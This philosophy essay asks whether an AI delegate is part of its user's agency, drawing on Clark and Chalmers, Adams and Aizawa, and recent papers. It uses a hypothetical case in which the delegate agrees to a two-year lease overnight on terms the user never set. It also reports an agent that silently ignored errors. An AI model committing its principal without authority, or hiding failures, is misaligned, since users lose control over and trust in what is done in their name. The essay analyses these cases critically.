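# Is an AI Delegate Part of a Person's Agency or Something the Person Depends On?

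## What it means for a delegate to be part of a person

According to the extended mind thesis, some of a person's thinking happens partly outside the body. The best-known version comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), whose main example is a forgetful man's notebook. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether such tools are part of a person's thinking or only something it depends on. Most of the test cases are notebooks, calculators and phones. AI agents are a harder case because they can also draft, decide and act for someone, and can do so for the same person over years.

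The principal is the person an AI agent works for, and the agent is her delegate. If the delegate is part of the principal, then perhaps its actions are hers, and she can hand much of her life to it without handing anything to anyone else. She may still run her own life if she only depends on the delegate, as a client depends on a lawyer, but that would need a different explanation.

### Maya and her delegate

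Maya is a hypothetical tenant. The same AI agent has had access to her mail, calendar and accounts for three years, and in one day it does the following for her.

(a) She asks the delegate what she promised her landlord last autumn, and it tells her she promised to repaint the hallway before the lease ran out. She had forgotten, but she accepts the answer as she would a memory of her own and goes out to buy paint.

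A tenant writes to her landlord to ask for a new lease. She types half a sentence and her AI delegate finishes it. She deletes the ending and tries another, and the delegate's next suggestion matches her change of tone. After twenty minutes the letter is finished, and she can't tell which phrases she thought of first.

(c) The landlord replies late in the evening, when Maya is asleep. She has told the delegate to keep the rent under a certain figure but has said nothing about the other terms. By the time she finds out at breakfast, the delegate has bargained for four hours and accepted a two-year lease in her name, conceding on the length to get the rent down.

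Products like this are already on sale. Meta released one in the United States in September 2026, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*, it can send emails, sell a car and book travel for its user. Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, so it keeps working on a request after the user leaves. Users choose which apps it can access and can withdraw that access, and a separate agent monitors its planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for permission. One Meta employee, pleased with how Muse had handled the logistics of a honeymoon, called it "the third participant", which is how people talk about a companion but not usually how they talk about their own memory.

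### Depending on a thing and being made of it

The encyclopedia entry *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) uses a car to explain the difference between a cause and a constituent. Fuel is causally relevant to the car's working, but a car with an empty tank is still a car. The motor helps constitute the car, because having one is part of what it is to be an automobile. Fuel may matter as much as the motor to whether the driver gets to work, so the difference cannot simply be one of importance.

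A delegate also isn't part of a person just because an explanation of what the person did has to mention it. The philosopher Robert Rupert (2004) points out in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that nobody fully understands Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing a good deal about the German economy of the 1920s, and that this does not make the economy part of the invasion. Similarly, a biographer would have to mention Maya's delegate to explain how she came to buy paint. People who think the delegate is part of her and people who think it is not agree on this.

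Extended cognition is the view that some of a person's cognitive states or processes have parts outside the body. Embedded cognition is the view that cognition stays within the organism but depends on things outside it, by Rupert's definition very heavily and in ways that nobody had expected. Both views give these outside things a large role, but they differ on whether the things are part of the cognition. The philosopher Michael Wheeler illustrates the difference with a person doing a jigsaw, who picks up the pieces and turns them to see what fits. If her cognition is embedded, handling the pieces makes the problem easier for her. If it is extended, the pieces are among the things that physically realise her thinking, in the same sense as her neurons. The same question in case (b) is whether the delegate's suggestions make it easier for Maya to compose her letter or are part of her composing.

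### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into slots. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They had also found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape will fit, before they have any idea where to put it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the screen does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the work of the button and screen shouldn't count too, when the only evident difference is where it happens.

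The parity principle generalises the point. According to the principle, something outside the body is part of a person's cognitive process if it helps solve a problem by doing something anyone would call cognitive if a brain did it. Its location doesn't matter. The principle doesn't explain what makes a process in the head cognitive, so applying it depends on our ability to recognise such a process.

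Clark and Chalmers use the example of a notebook to extend their argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking up what he needs. He hears about the same exhibition, reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because the notebook entry played the same role for him as the stored memory did for Inga.

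Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and learned the address on reading it. They argue that this adds a needless step. Otto uses the notebook for everything, so every explanation of his actions would have to include his beliefs about it, yet nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there instead. If beliefs explain where people walk, Otto and his twin have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

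A library book does not become part of a reader's mind on this view, and to mark the difference Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case, often nicknamed the conditions of "glue and trust":

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. On retrieving it, he endorses it automatically.
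4. He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They consider the first three crucial and the last arguable, since a person might acquire a belief without ever consciously endorsing it. They also expect some borderline cases to have no definite answer.

Case (a) fits this list well. Maya consults the delegate about all such matters, gets her answer at once and does not question it, and she made the promise herself. A less dependable product would fit less well. In the same news report, a Meta employee asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out fast, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Occasional lapses do not disqualify a resource, because Inga's memory is also unavailable at times, such as when she is asleep or drunk. But a resource that is often missing when its user needs it cannot serve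 as memory does. Case (c) fits the list badly because Maya has never endorsed the two-year term and, while she is asleep, is not retrieving anything she could endorse.

A delegate's ability to answer back does not by itself prevent it from being part of a person. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs might be embodied in her secretary, her accountant or her collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and access. But their passage covers only beliefs and perhaps desires, in the case of a waiter who knows a regular's favourite dishes. Clark and Chalmers do not discuss whether the secretary's actions are also her employer's actions.

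### Process, self and agency

"The delegate is part of Maya" might mean that the delegate's work is part of one of her cognitive processes, so that its search through last autumn's mail is a step in her remembering. It might mean that the stored record is one of the beliefs in her mind, or that she herself is made partly of software. Or it might mean that the delegate belongs to her agency, so that when it decides on two years, she has decided on two years. People easily move from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own argument.

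Clark and Chalmers argue separately for extended processing and extended belief. After arguing that processing extends into the world, they note that a critic could accept this and still hold that the brain alone fixes every belief and desire, so they use the case of Otto and his notebook to argue that beliefs can extend too. They then argue that a person's standing beliefs are part of who she is, so if some of them lie outside her skin, part of her does too, and it is better to "see agents themselves as spread into the world". This is a claim about what an agent is made of. A notebook does not act, so the case does not raise the question of whether a tool's actions belong to its user.

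Other writers separate these steps more firmly. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, says it is not obvious that extended processes involve extended mental states. Sprevak (2019), in *Extended Cognition*, confines the thesis to the information-processing side of mental life and says it has inspired similar but separate claims about other matters, including intentional agency and the self. Rupert notes that even Clark sometimes resists the idea of an extended self, partly out of concern for agency and moral responsibility. The philosopher Brie Gertler thinks the real dispute with Clark and Chalmers is about which states are mental in the sense that defines the self, and Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, argues that the self cannot extend at all. Rupert grants that refuting extended cognition would not disprove an extended self, though it would remove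 one of the strongest reasons for believing in one.

### The argument from coupling to agency

Coupling is a reliable causal connection, one-way or two-way, between a person and something outside her. Someone could use this idea to argue that because Maya's delegate is so close to her, she is still in charge. The version of that argument below is a reconstruction, and Clark and Chalmers do not make it.

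1. The delegate is tightly coupled to the principal.
2. What is tightly coupled to the principal is part of her.
3. What a part of her does, she does.
4. So what the delegate decides and does, she decides and does, and her agency is preserved.

The conclusion follows only if "part" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and it may not. Close coupling seems most persuasive as a reason to call something part of a cognitive process, but premise 3 seems plausible only for something that is part of the agent in a much fuller sense.

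Premise 1 is clearly true of the letter, which Maya and the delegate wrote by reacting to each other every few seconds. It is much less clearly true of the lease, because the delegate spent those four hours trading messages with the landlord's side and none with Maya. The lease is also hard to fit with Chalmers's revised statement of the thesis, in which outside things become parts of a mind through the person's perceiving and acting on them. Maya was doing neither. A defender can answer that coupling continues between uses, since Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind even while it is closed in his pocket. But unlike the closed notebook, the delegate was acting while out of contact with Maya, including signing the lease.

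Most of the critics attack premise 2. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that causal connection, however close, does not make one thing part of another, and they call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Rupert makes a scientific objection to the same premise. He argues that an ordinary thinker who relies heavily on outside help explains everything the extended thinker was supposed to explain. Attempts to repair the premise appeal to two-way feedback, or to experiments that change the part to see how the whole responds and then change the whole to see how the part responds. Chalmers disowns the premise, saying that the case for the extended mind rests on parity and was never an inference from coupling to constitution. But "The Extended Mind" (1998) also describes person and object as a coupled system that counts as cognitive in its own right, so it is fair to test two versions of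 premise 2, one based on tight coupling and the other on sameness of role.

Another objection is that Maya and the delegate make up a larger whole that is not Maya. Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, distinguishes a person whose own mind extends from a person who belongs to a broader system with mental states of its own. If the delegate is part of such a composite agent, or is a second agent, premise 2 fails because the delegate is not part of her, and premise 3 does not apply.

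Premise 3 can be disputed even if everything before it is true. Maya's diaphragm is part of her, but when it spasms she hiccups without deciding to. For the two-year lease to be her decision, the delegate would have to be a part of her that is connected in the right way to what she wants and would stand by.

### What the companies claim

Firms that sell personal AI promise that it will give people more agency. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg signed in July 2025, predicts that people will have "greater agency to improve the world in the directions they choose". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) promises everyone an agent that will work around the clock on their behalf, and expects this to create an abundance of personal agency. In OpenAI's *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that AI "will give people more capability and agency".

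None of these rests on the four-step argument. The 2025 statement describes putting power in people's hands "to direct it towards what they value", and a person directs something other than themselves. The 2026 essay adds that agents should share a person's goals and values, and that most of the world's machine intelligence should work under people's direction and be spread widely enough that no one holder dominates the rest. Altman relies on wide access, user autonomy and decentralised power, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems to stay "subject to human control". Meta's essay mentions trust, as does the discussion of Otto, but for a different reason. Meta argues that people will not adopt an agent they distrust, whereas Clark and Chalmers treat trust as one of the things that could make a resource part of a mind.

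In Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, calls Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asks for controllable AI tools instead. He and Zuckerberg disagree about whether people will direct these systems, but neither suggests that the systems will be part of the people who use them.

The claim that a person controls a delegate is weaker than the claim that the delegate is part of her, and it could be true even if every argument for the extended mind failed. It also applies only to what she controls. Maya set a ceiling on the rent, so the delegate carried out her decision about that, but she gave no direction about the length of the lease. Someone could argue that she still chose the two-year term because she gave the delegate general authority, as people do with lawyers and estate agents, but that makes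 the delegate her representative rather than part of her. If the delegate were part of her, there would be a stronger reason to treat the choice as hers, because nobody asks whether Inga was supervising her memory before crediting her with knowing the way to the museum.

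## The case that a closely coupled delegate is part of the person

A delegate that talks and works things out is more like a secretary or accountant than like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggest that such people might hold some of a person's beliefs, and see "no reason why not, in principle". Their first example is an unusually interdependent couple, in which one partner's beliefs may do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. For example, a husband might keep track of every family birthday, and his wife might ask him when one is as readily as she would search her own memory. Few relationships involve that much trust and reliance on every subject, but many do on one, so Maya's accountant could hold some of her beliefs about her taxes without holding any about her hallway.

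The people in these cases are connected mainly through language, and so are Maya and her delegate. A critic might object that a few typed words are a much narrower channel than the one between a person's memory and the rest of her brain. Clark and Chalmers answer with the example of Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her mind. Lucy may be slower, but as long as she can retrieve the address, she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Another critic might say that Maya has to read the delegate's answer, whereas Inga simply recalls. Clark and Chalmers reply that this begs the question. If Maya and the delegate form one system, the answer travels inside that system, much as a signal travels inside a brain.

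Clark and Chalmers think people ought to call Otto's notebook entry a belief, though they do not claim that ordinary speakers already would. They favor this use because the word would then cover everything that guides action in the same way and would explain more. If they are right, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person, so a company that deleted Maya's records might have damaged her memory and not just lost her files. Some of what looks like communication would also be closer to thought, so Maya would have been remembering when she asked about the hallway.

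### Who is extended by what

Clark still defends the general picture in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that people should judge the threats and promises of AI with this in mind. If he is right, nothing about human thinking rules out an AI component, but it takes a further argument to show that a particular delegate is one. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) apply the idea to AI safety in *AI as Part of Self*. They argue that safety has to come from designing the person and the AI as one cognitive system whose members regulate each other, not from constraining an external system.

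Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, applied the idea to a chatbot they built, Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They gave a language model an external store of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words cut into short passages, instead of retraining the model. When a user types a question, an app finds the passages closest in meaning and sends them to the model with the question. Here the model is in Otto's position and the store is its notebook, so the extended thinker, if there is one, is the model, not the user.

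Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to the same OpenAI model with and without the store. Without it, the model took "Who is Otto?" as a question about a Germanic name. With it, the model described the man with the notebook. But when they told the model to impersonate Clark, it sometimes did almost as well without the store, so it must have picked up some of his philosophy in training. They conclude that this overlap does not matter as long as the model uses what the app retrieves. A person who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper may also be able to do it in her head, but that doesn't change what she is doing when she uses the paper. By the same reasoning, the fact that Maya might have remembered the hallway by herself a week later would not count against her delegate.

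Smart and colleagues see a bigger problem in what starts the process. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but Digital Andy's model doesn't start the search. The app takes the question, searches the store, calls the model and delivers the answer. They ask why anyone should treat the app as part of the model's processing when it would be just as natural to treat the model as part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, although they explain in a note that this is the lead author's view and that the three disagree about how much the problem matters. The problem would not arise with newer models that determine when to search or use a tool.

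The same consideration supports treating the delegate as part of Maya in the hallway case, but counts against it in the lease case. Smart and colleagues imagine a helper, George, who looks things up for Otto, and they say Otto might still be the believer if George is responding to his requests or anticipating what he needs. Maya asked about her promise, so the delegate was in George's position. With the lease, the landlord's message started the work, and the delegate consulted the limit Maya had set. The delegate seems to have used her instruction as a resource for its bargaining more than she used the delegate as a resource for hers. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes an earlier statement by Clark that thinking stays centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it, and that the organism is "currently the most active element", which Maya was not for four hours that night.

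### From modelling a person to being part of her

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, argues that an AI system that works with someone for long enough can stop being a model of her thinking and become part of it. This conclusion would support the claim that Maya's delegate is part of her. The argument assumes functionalism, the view that a process counts as remembering or deciding because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. It also assumes that if a machine can learn the behaviour a mental function produces, the function requires nothing beyond what shows up in behaviour. Zhao calls this second assumption the theory's central bet.

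The system has to meet three conditions together:

1. *Bidirectional adaptation.* The system learns how this particular user decides, and she changes how she thinks in ways that depend on this particular system. Zhao suggests a minimum of six months. The formal requirement is $I(H_t; A_t) > \tau$, which means that the state of the human $H$ and the state of the AI $A$ carry more than a threshold amount of information about each other.
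2. *Functional equivalence.* The system performs a mental function nearly as well as she did at the start, or $\phi(c_i, A_t) \ge (1-\delta)\,\phi(c_i, H_0)$. Here $\phi$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully something carries out the function $c_i$, and $\delta$ is the permitted shortfall. The system must also cope with new situations and have an internal structure that corresponds to hers, so a list of her past answers would fail.
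3. *Causal coupling.* Changing the system changes what she goes on to think, or $P(H_{t+1} \mid do(A_t := a')) \neq P(H_{t+1})$. In words, the odds of her being in a given state next are different if an experimenter steps in and sets the system to $a'$. The effect has to be specific to her and not one that the system would have on anybody.

Zhao's evidence is mostly that the ingredients already exist. Scheduling assistants learn when their users like to work, and email software completes sentences that people send unaltered. Programmers using the coding assistant Copilot reorganise their work around it. In another experiment, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. Zhao concedes that the Copilot and opinion results might reflect lost skill or the pull of a suggestion, and that neither study measured how both the person and the AI adapted,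 together with the link between them. Zhao also cites a benchmark of 84 tasks on which written files of human expertise raised AI agents' completion rates by 16 to 23 percentage points. This is good evidence that machines can absorb what people know, but it gives little reason to think the machines then become part of those people's minds.

The argument moves from coupling to constitution with the third condition. Zhao writes that a system that meets only the first two "remains a high-fidelity external model", and that one that also meets the third is no longer external to the process it tracks. But the inequality establishes only that the system's state is one of the causes of Maya's later thoughts. A close friend's advice would pass the same test, including the requirement that the effect be specific to her.

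Zhao anticipates another form of this objection, that an accurate weather model is not part of the atmosphere. Zhao replies that a weather model sits outside the atmosphere, whereas an AI in a continuous feedback loop with its user is inside her thinking. Once a system meets all three conditions, Zhao says, critics must name an observable property that a genuine extension has and the system lacks. Functionalism supports part of this argument, because a system that does everything remembering does may really be remembering, whereas a model of a storm is never wet.

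That still leaves open whose remembering it is. Zhao says that if the system were disconnected from its user, it would become an autonomous replica that could carry out her mental functions by itself. The process inside the machine could therefore be the same before and after the disconnection, and only the connection would make it hers. A critic can accept that the delegate thinks, and that its thinking lacks nothing, and still ask why a connection should make that thinking Maya's.

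Zhao also ranks systems on a five-level scale, which creates two difficulties. The scale puts a notebook at the bottom, as mere tool use, so the theory excludes the most famous example from Clark and Chalmers, even though it draws on their work. Zhao also places the change from model to component at the middle level, where mutual adaptation begins, but functional equivalence arrives only at the next level up. If all three conditions are necessary, a personal assistant at the middle level should still be outside its user's mind. If it is inside, coupling and adaptation are enough without equivalence.

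If the delegate negotiates the lease as Maya would have, functional equivalence gives Zhao a reason to count the negotiation as Maya's even though she was asleep. Clark and Chalmers offer no such reason. But the required match is loose. In Zhao's example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy, and a system would need to reach 69%. It could pass while getting almost a third of Maya's choices wrong, which matters more for a two-year lease than for tomorrow's meetings.

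### Midtended cognition and autonomous tools

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think the extended mind is the wrong model for cases like Maya's letter. In their opening example, a conference speaker cannot find the word for Gilles Deleuze's prose. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker takes it and carries on, because it is what she had wanted to say. Generative AI can offer people words like this all the time, fitted to everything they have written before.

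They call the result midtended cognition, a name meant to fall between "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person deliberately makes something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the product. They argue that older accounts of extended cognition don't fit because those accounts assume that only the person produces anything with a purpose. Working with generative AI is like working with clay that shapes itself in anticipation of the potter's hands. They don't think the person is collaborating with somebody either, since in their view generative AI is not an autonomous agent. Its output has a purposeful structure because it was trained on things people made for their own purposes.

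Such cases vary in width and depth. Width is how much of the person's context and history the system draws on, from the last word she typed to everything she has ever read or written. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions are interleaved. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call an exchange of whole emails or pictures a conversation, and midtended cognition begins at a finer scale, with the phrases and words inside a sentence. Maya's letter is a good example, but her lease is not, because the delegate delivered a finished agreement and she was doing no bargaining of her own that it could contribute to.

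Their definition includes the word "constitutive", so it cannot also be the argument that the delegate's contributions are constitutive. The support for that claim is that people adopt suggestions as their own. But when the speaker adopts "abstruse", the word becomes part of her sentence, which does not show that her colleague's search for the word was part of her thinking. They recognise that her feeling of authorship cannot settle the matter either. They imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine and may well feel that she chose it, although her AI glasses whispered the name of a brand that had paid for the promotion.

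Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, argue that an autonomous AI system can still extend a user's cognition, and that an extension need not improve her abilities. They reject the assumption, which they find in Hernandez-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019), that a delegate is less able to be part of a person if it does more by itself. Using a classification from Fasoli's *Substitutive, Complementary and Constitutive Cognitive Artifacts*, they distinguish substitutive, complementary and constitutive relations between a person and an AI system.

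In the ordinary sense of the words, the delegate complements Maya's writing when they draft a letter together and substitutes for her bargaining when it bargains while she sleeps. If she came to plan her life in a way that nobody could without such an agent, the delegate would be constitutive of that planning. The same delegate can therefore relate to her in several ways, and a single verdict on whether it is part of her may be too coarse. Substitution is the hardest of these relations to reconcile with being a part. When the delegate bargains in Maya's place, she does no bargaining that it could be part of, unless its bargaining already counts as hers.

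### Maya's three tasks

The glue-and-trust conditions fit the hallway case but not the lease case, though the details vary by condition. It is harder to say whether they fit the letter case.

The constant-use condition is that the person seldom acts without consulting the resource. The hallway case meets it, and so does the letter if Maya usually writes this way. The lease case reverses it, because the resource acted without consulting the person.

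*Easy access.* The hallway case also meets this condition, as does the letter, since suggestions appear as she types. She could read the record of the negotiation just as easily, but only at breakfast, too late for it to guide what she did about the lease.

Maya accepts suggestions for the letter less readily than the answer about the hallway, since she deletes one ending and asks for another. This may show only that the condition of automatic endorsement suits remembering better than writing. People also reject phrases they think of themselves, and nobody concludes that those phrases came from outside their minds. If she approves of the lease's terms at breakfast, she is making a new decision about an agreement that already exists.

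The delegate only partly meets the condition of past endorsement, which requires that the person consciously accepted the information earlier. Maya made the promise about the hallway herself. But Otto reads back his own words, while the delegate composes a new answer from what it finds and could get the deadline wrong. Most of the phrases in the letter are new to her, and the rent is the only term of the lease that meets the condition.

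The hallway is therefore a strong case of extended memory. The verdict on the letter depends on whether a test for beliefs applies to writing. The parity principle may suit the letter better, since people also try out phrases in their heads. The lease fails nearly all of the test's conditions. Even the hallway case has a weakness, because the company that runs the delegate can change how it answers from one day to the next. Clark and Chalmers leave open a similar question about whether Otto believes what someone else has written in his notebook.

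### Trusting it and checking it

The best case for counting the delegate as part of Maya depends on her not checking its answers. Parsell (2006) argues that information from any outside resource that a person often cross-checks is unlike information flowing inside her head, and so is not part of a mental process. On this view, AI would not extend the minds of people who follow the usual advice to check its answers.

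Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) draw that conclusion in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They cite 2024 research in which language models expressed 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right, and they report that automatic endorsement is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. A person who uses a model well will therefore not endorse its answers automatically, so by the classical conditions the model is "consulted, not extended". The research covers older models, and a more accurate delegate would deserve more trust. But accuracy alone would not remove the difficulty if Maya still could not tell which of its answers were wrong.

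Clark's condition allows some checking, which removes part of the conflict. In his later wording, a person must endorse the information more or less automatically, usually without scrutinizing it, and trust it about as much as a clear memory. People sometimes check even clear memories, for instance by looking up the time of a train they are sure about. Maya could likewise open the landlord's old email now and then and still treat the delegate as her memory. But she would not meet the condition if she checked every answer, as a cautious user of an unreliable system would have to.

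Clark, in *What ‘Extended Me’ Knows*, describes the conflict as a dilemma in which the more something seems to be part of a person's mind, the less it seems to be something she can skillfully judge whether to trust. He answers that much of this skill, which he calls epistemic hygiene, works below awareness. He bases one form of it on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will encounter and responds when a prediction fails. Maya might accept most of the delegate's answers without thought and still stop in surprise if it told her that she had promised to rebuild the staircase. Clark then asks how much deliberate care we can also reasonably expect from the person.

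This answer works well for mistakes that surprise Maya, but less well for plausible ones, such as a deadline that is wrong by a month. A delegate that has learned what she expects will tend to make plausible mistakes, so she would need some independent way to catch them. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup have proposed a further condition of roughly this kind. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Extended Epistemology*, they require a person to have a reliable and non-circular basis for endorsing the resource's reliability. Maya could not meet this condition by asking the delegate whether it is reliable, but she might meet it by comparing a sample of its answers with the landlord's emails.

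In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) makes maintainability one of the conditions for an AI system to be part of a person. The person must keep evaluating whether the system is still available, accessible and trustworthy, and expel it if it fails. The condition is needed because an AI system can change, and can change its user's preferences too, whereas a notebook that was reliable when Otto began to use it will probably stay reliable. The system must also be subordinate to the person and have an off-switch before the two are coupled. Oliveira would rather people put off coupling with AI systems until they understand them better.

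If constant evaluation means judging every answer, maintainability contradicts automatic endorsement. The two are compatible if Maya reviews the delegate's record every few months and accepts its answers without question in between. The hallway could then still count as her memory, since people also check how reliable their own memory is. Someone who finds that she is bad with names, for example, starts writing them down.

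The power to expel the delegate is harder to reconcile with the idea that it is part of her. Otto can throw away his notebook, so on Clark and Chalmers's view something a person can discard may still be part of their mind. But Oliveira wants the human to supervise a system that might pursue its own goals, which is the kind of supervision a client needs over an agent. The supervision also has to come in time. A review every few months would catch a delegate that kept misremembering promises, but switching the delegate off would not release Maya from a two-year lease it had already agreed to.

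## Adams and Aizawa: coupling does not make a part

Constant use, easy access, trust and an off-switch all concern how Maya and her delegate are connected. On Adams and Aizawa's view, no list of such connections could show that the delegate is part of her mind, because the list leaves out what goes on inside the delegate. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* makes the point with a joke. Asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician.

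### What the fallacy is

Adams and Aizawa use ordinary cases to show why it is a fallacy to infer constitution from coupling. Nerve cells make a muscle contract by releasing a chemical where they meet it. The cells are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it, and releasing the chemical is not part of contracting. *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* adds the example of a thermostat. A metal strip inside it expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, turning the air conditioning on and off, which changes the temperature again. The strip and the room's temperature affect each other, but the expansion takes place only in the strip.

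Few philosophers would openly infer constitution from coupling. Adams and Aizawa present their version of the inference as a reconstruction, and say that writers usually slip from one to the other without noticing. One of their examples is Raymond Gibbs, who describes how a windsurfer and the rig continually affect each other, and then treats the intention to windsurf as spread over the person, the device and the environment. According to Aizawa's *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, philosophers now widely accept that the simplest version of the inference is a mistake, but it is still common. In a recent case, Zhao moves from an AI system's causal influence on its user to the claim that the system is part of the user's thinking.

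Adams and Aizawa sometimes overstate their objection. They say that by Clark's reasoning, a rock that someone always carried, used and trusted would be part of her memory. But the glue-and-trust conditions require a person to retrieve information from the resource, and a rock holds none for her to retrieve.

The nerve and the thermostat show that the second premise of the argument from coupling to agency, that whatever is tightly coupled to the principal is part of her, needs support from something besides the coupling. They do not show that the delegate is outside Maya's mind, because a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. The cells that store her own memories, for example, are coupled to the rest of her brain and are part of her mind.

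### A system and the processes in it

A defender can still claim that Maya and the delegate together form a cognitive system, as Clark and Chalmers say of a person and a tool that act on each other. Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant this, because a process can occur in a cognitive system without being cognitive. In an air-conditioning system, for example, the cooling of air at the coil may count as air conditioning, but the current in the thermostat does not.

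An extended cognitive system has some components outside the head, whereas an extended cognitive process takes place partly outside the head. Maya and the delegate could form an extended cognitive system even if the delegate's search through her mail is not part of her remembering.

This would be enough to show that the delegate belongs to the equipment Maya thinks with, but not that she made the decisions about the lease. If the delegate is to Maya what the volume control is to the speakers, its bargaining can affect what she decides without being part of her deciding.

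### The mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa say that if coupling does not make something part of a cognitive process, then the thing's own nature must do so. They want a mark of the cognitive, meaning whatever distinguishes cognitive processes from all others, and they admit that psychology has no established account of one. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content.

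Non-derived content is meaning that a state has independently of anyone's convention or interpretation. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it would, but Maya's thought about her hallway doesn't depend on any such agreement for its meaning. Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states could hardly get their content by agreement. People have to be able to identify a sign to give it a meaning, and nobody can identify the particular state of Maya's brain that carries this thought. Other people work out what she is thinking from what she says and does.

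This gives Adams and Aizawa an answer to the Tetris example. A player who rotates a shape in her head works with a mental representation of it. The shapes on the screen are the blocks she has to rotate, not representations of them. So when she rotates them with the button, nothing on the screen has non-derived content, and what happens there is not cognition.

Adams and Aizawa add the requirement about causal processes because they think cognition is a narrow kind of information processing. DVD players, mobile phones and garage-door openers that detect whether someone is standing under the door all process information too, but none of them thinks. They say the brain differs from these devices in the principles by which it processes information. They mention Weber's law, according to which the smallest difference a person can notice between two weights grows in proportion to the weights, and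 the laws that govern how people form and retain memories.

Adams and Aizawa call their view contingent intracranialism because they present it as a finding about the actual world. If surgeons replaced the light-sensitive cells of a retina with synthetic cells that worked in the same way, some of a person's cognition might take place in artificial parts. Adams and Aizawa also accept the parity principle, which they take to mean only that being inside the head is not the mark of the cognitive. So they can exclude Maya's delegate only if it lacks the right content or works in the wrong way, not just because it is a machine or is outside her skull.

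### Clark's reply

Clark answers with a parallel joke in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. He asks why a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral pattern in front of it, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. Clark says it is crazy to suppose that a neuron thinks. But the neuron is still part of the system with which the monkey sees, so the fact that a pencil does not think cannot show that it isn't part of the mathematician's thinking.

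The same holds for other properties. Even if a system must be capable of conscious awareness to count as cognitive, it does not follow that each of its parts must be aware. A moral agent may need to be able to reason about the good of others, but no one expects this of every part of her brain.

According to Clark, he and Chalmers meant coupling to explain incorporation, which is how an object becomes part of a cognitive system instead of something the system merely uses. He says they never meant that coupling makes a notebook cognitive in its own right. He agrees that most couplings do not lead to incorporation, and says that is why the original paper spent so much effort on the conditions of glue and trust.

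Clark then argues that Adams and Aizawa need coupling too. Even if they are right that only things with a certain nature can be parts of a mind, something must still determine whether such a thing belongs to this mind, another mind or none. Clark finds it hard to see what could determine this except some kind of coupling, present or past. His point is more pressing for delegates than for notebooks. Suppose Maya's landlord also has a delegate, and the same AI model runs both. The two delegates then have the same nature, so if one is part of Maya and the other part of the landlord, only their connections and records could explain the difference.

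The two sides also disagree about how much of a cognitive process must have non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa had conceded that the amount was unclear, which Clark thought left room for Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa replied that a process with no non-derived content is not cognitive. Clark answered that the notebook's words may get their meaning from convention, but the whole process of looking something up includes states of Otto's brain, which have non-derived content. While the notebook is closed, it contributes to what Otto believes because of what would happen if he opened it, and that would also involve his brain.

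Clark supports this with imaginary Martians who can store exact images of pages they have seen and read them later at will. He thinks most people would count the stored images as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian read them. Yet the images contain only conventional writing. Clark sees no reason, except a prejudice in favour of skin and skull, to count the Martian's store as memory but not Otto's notebook.

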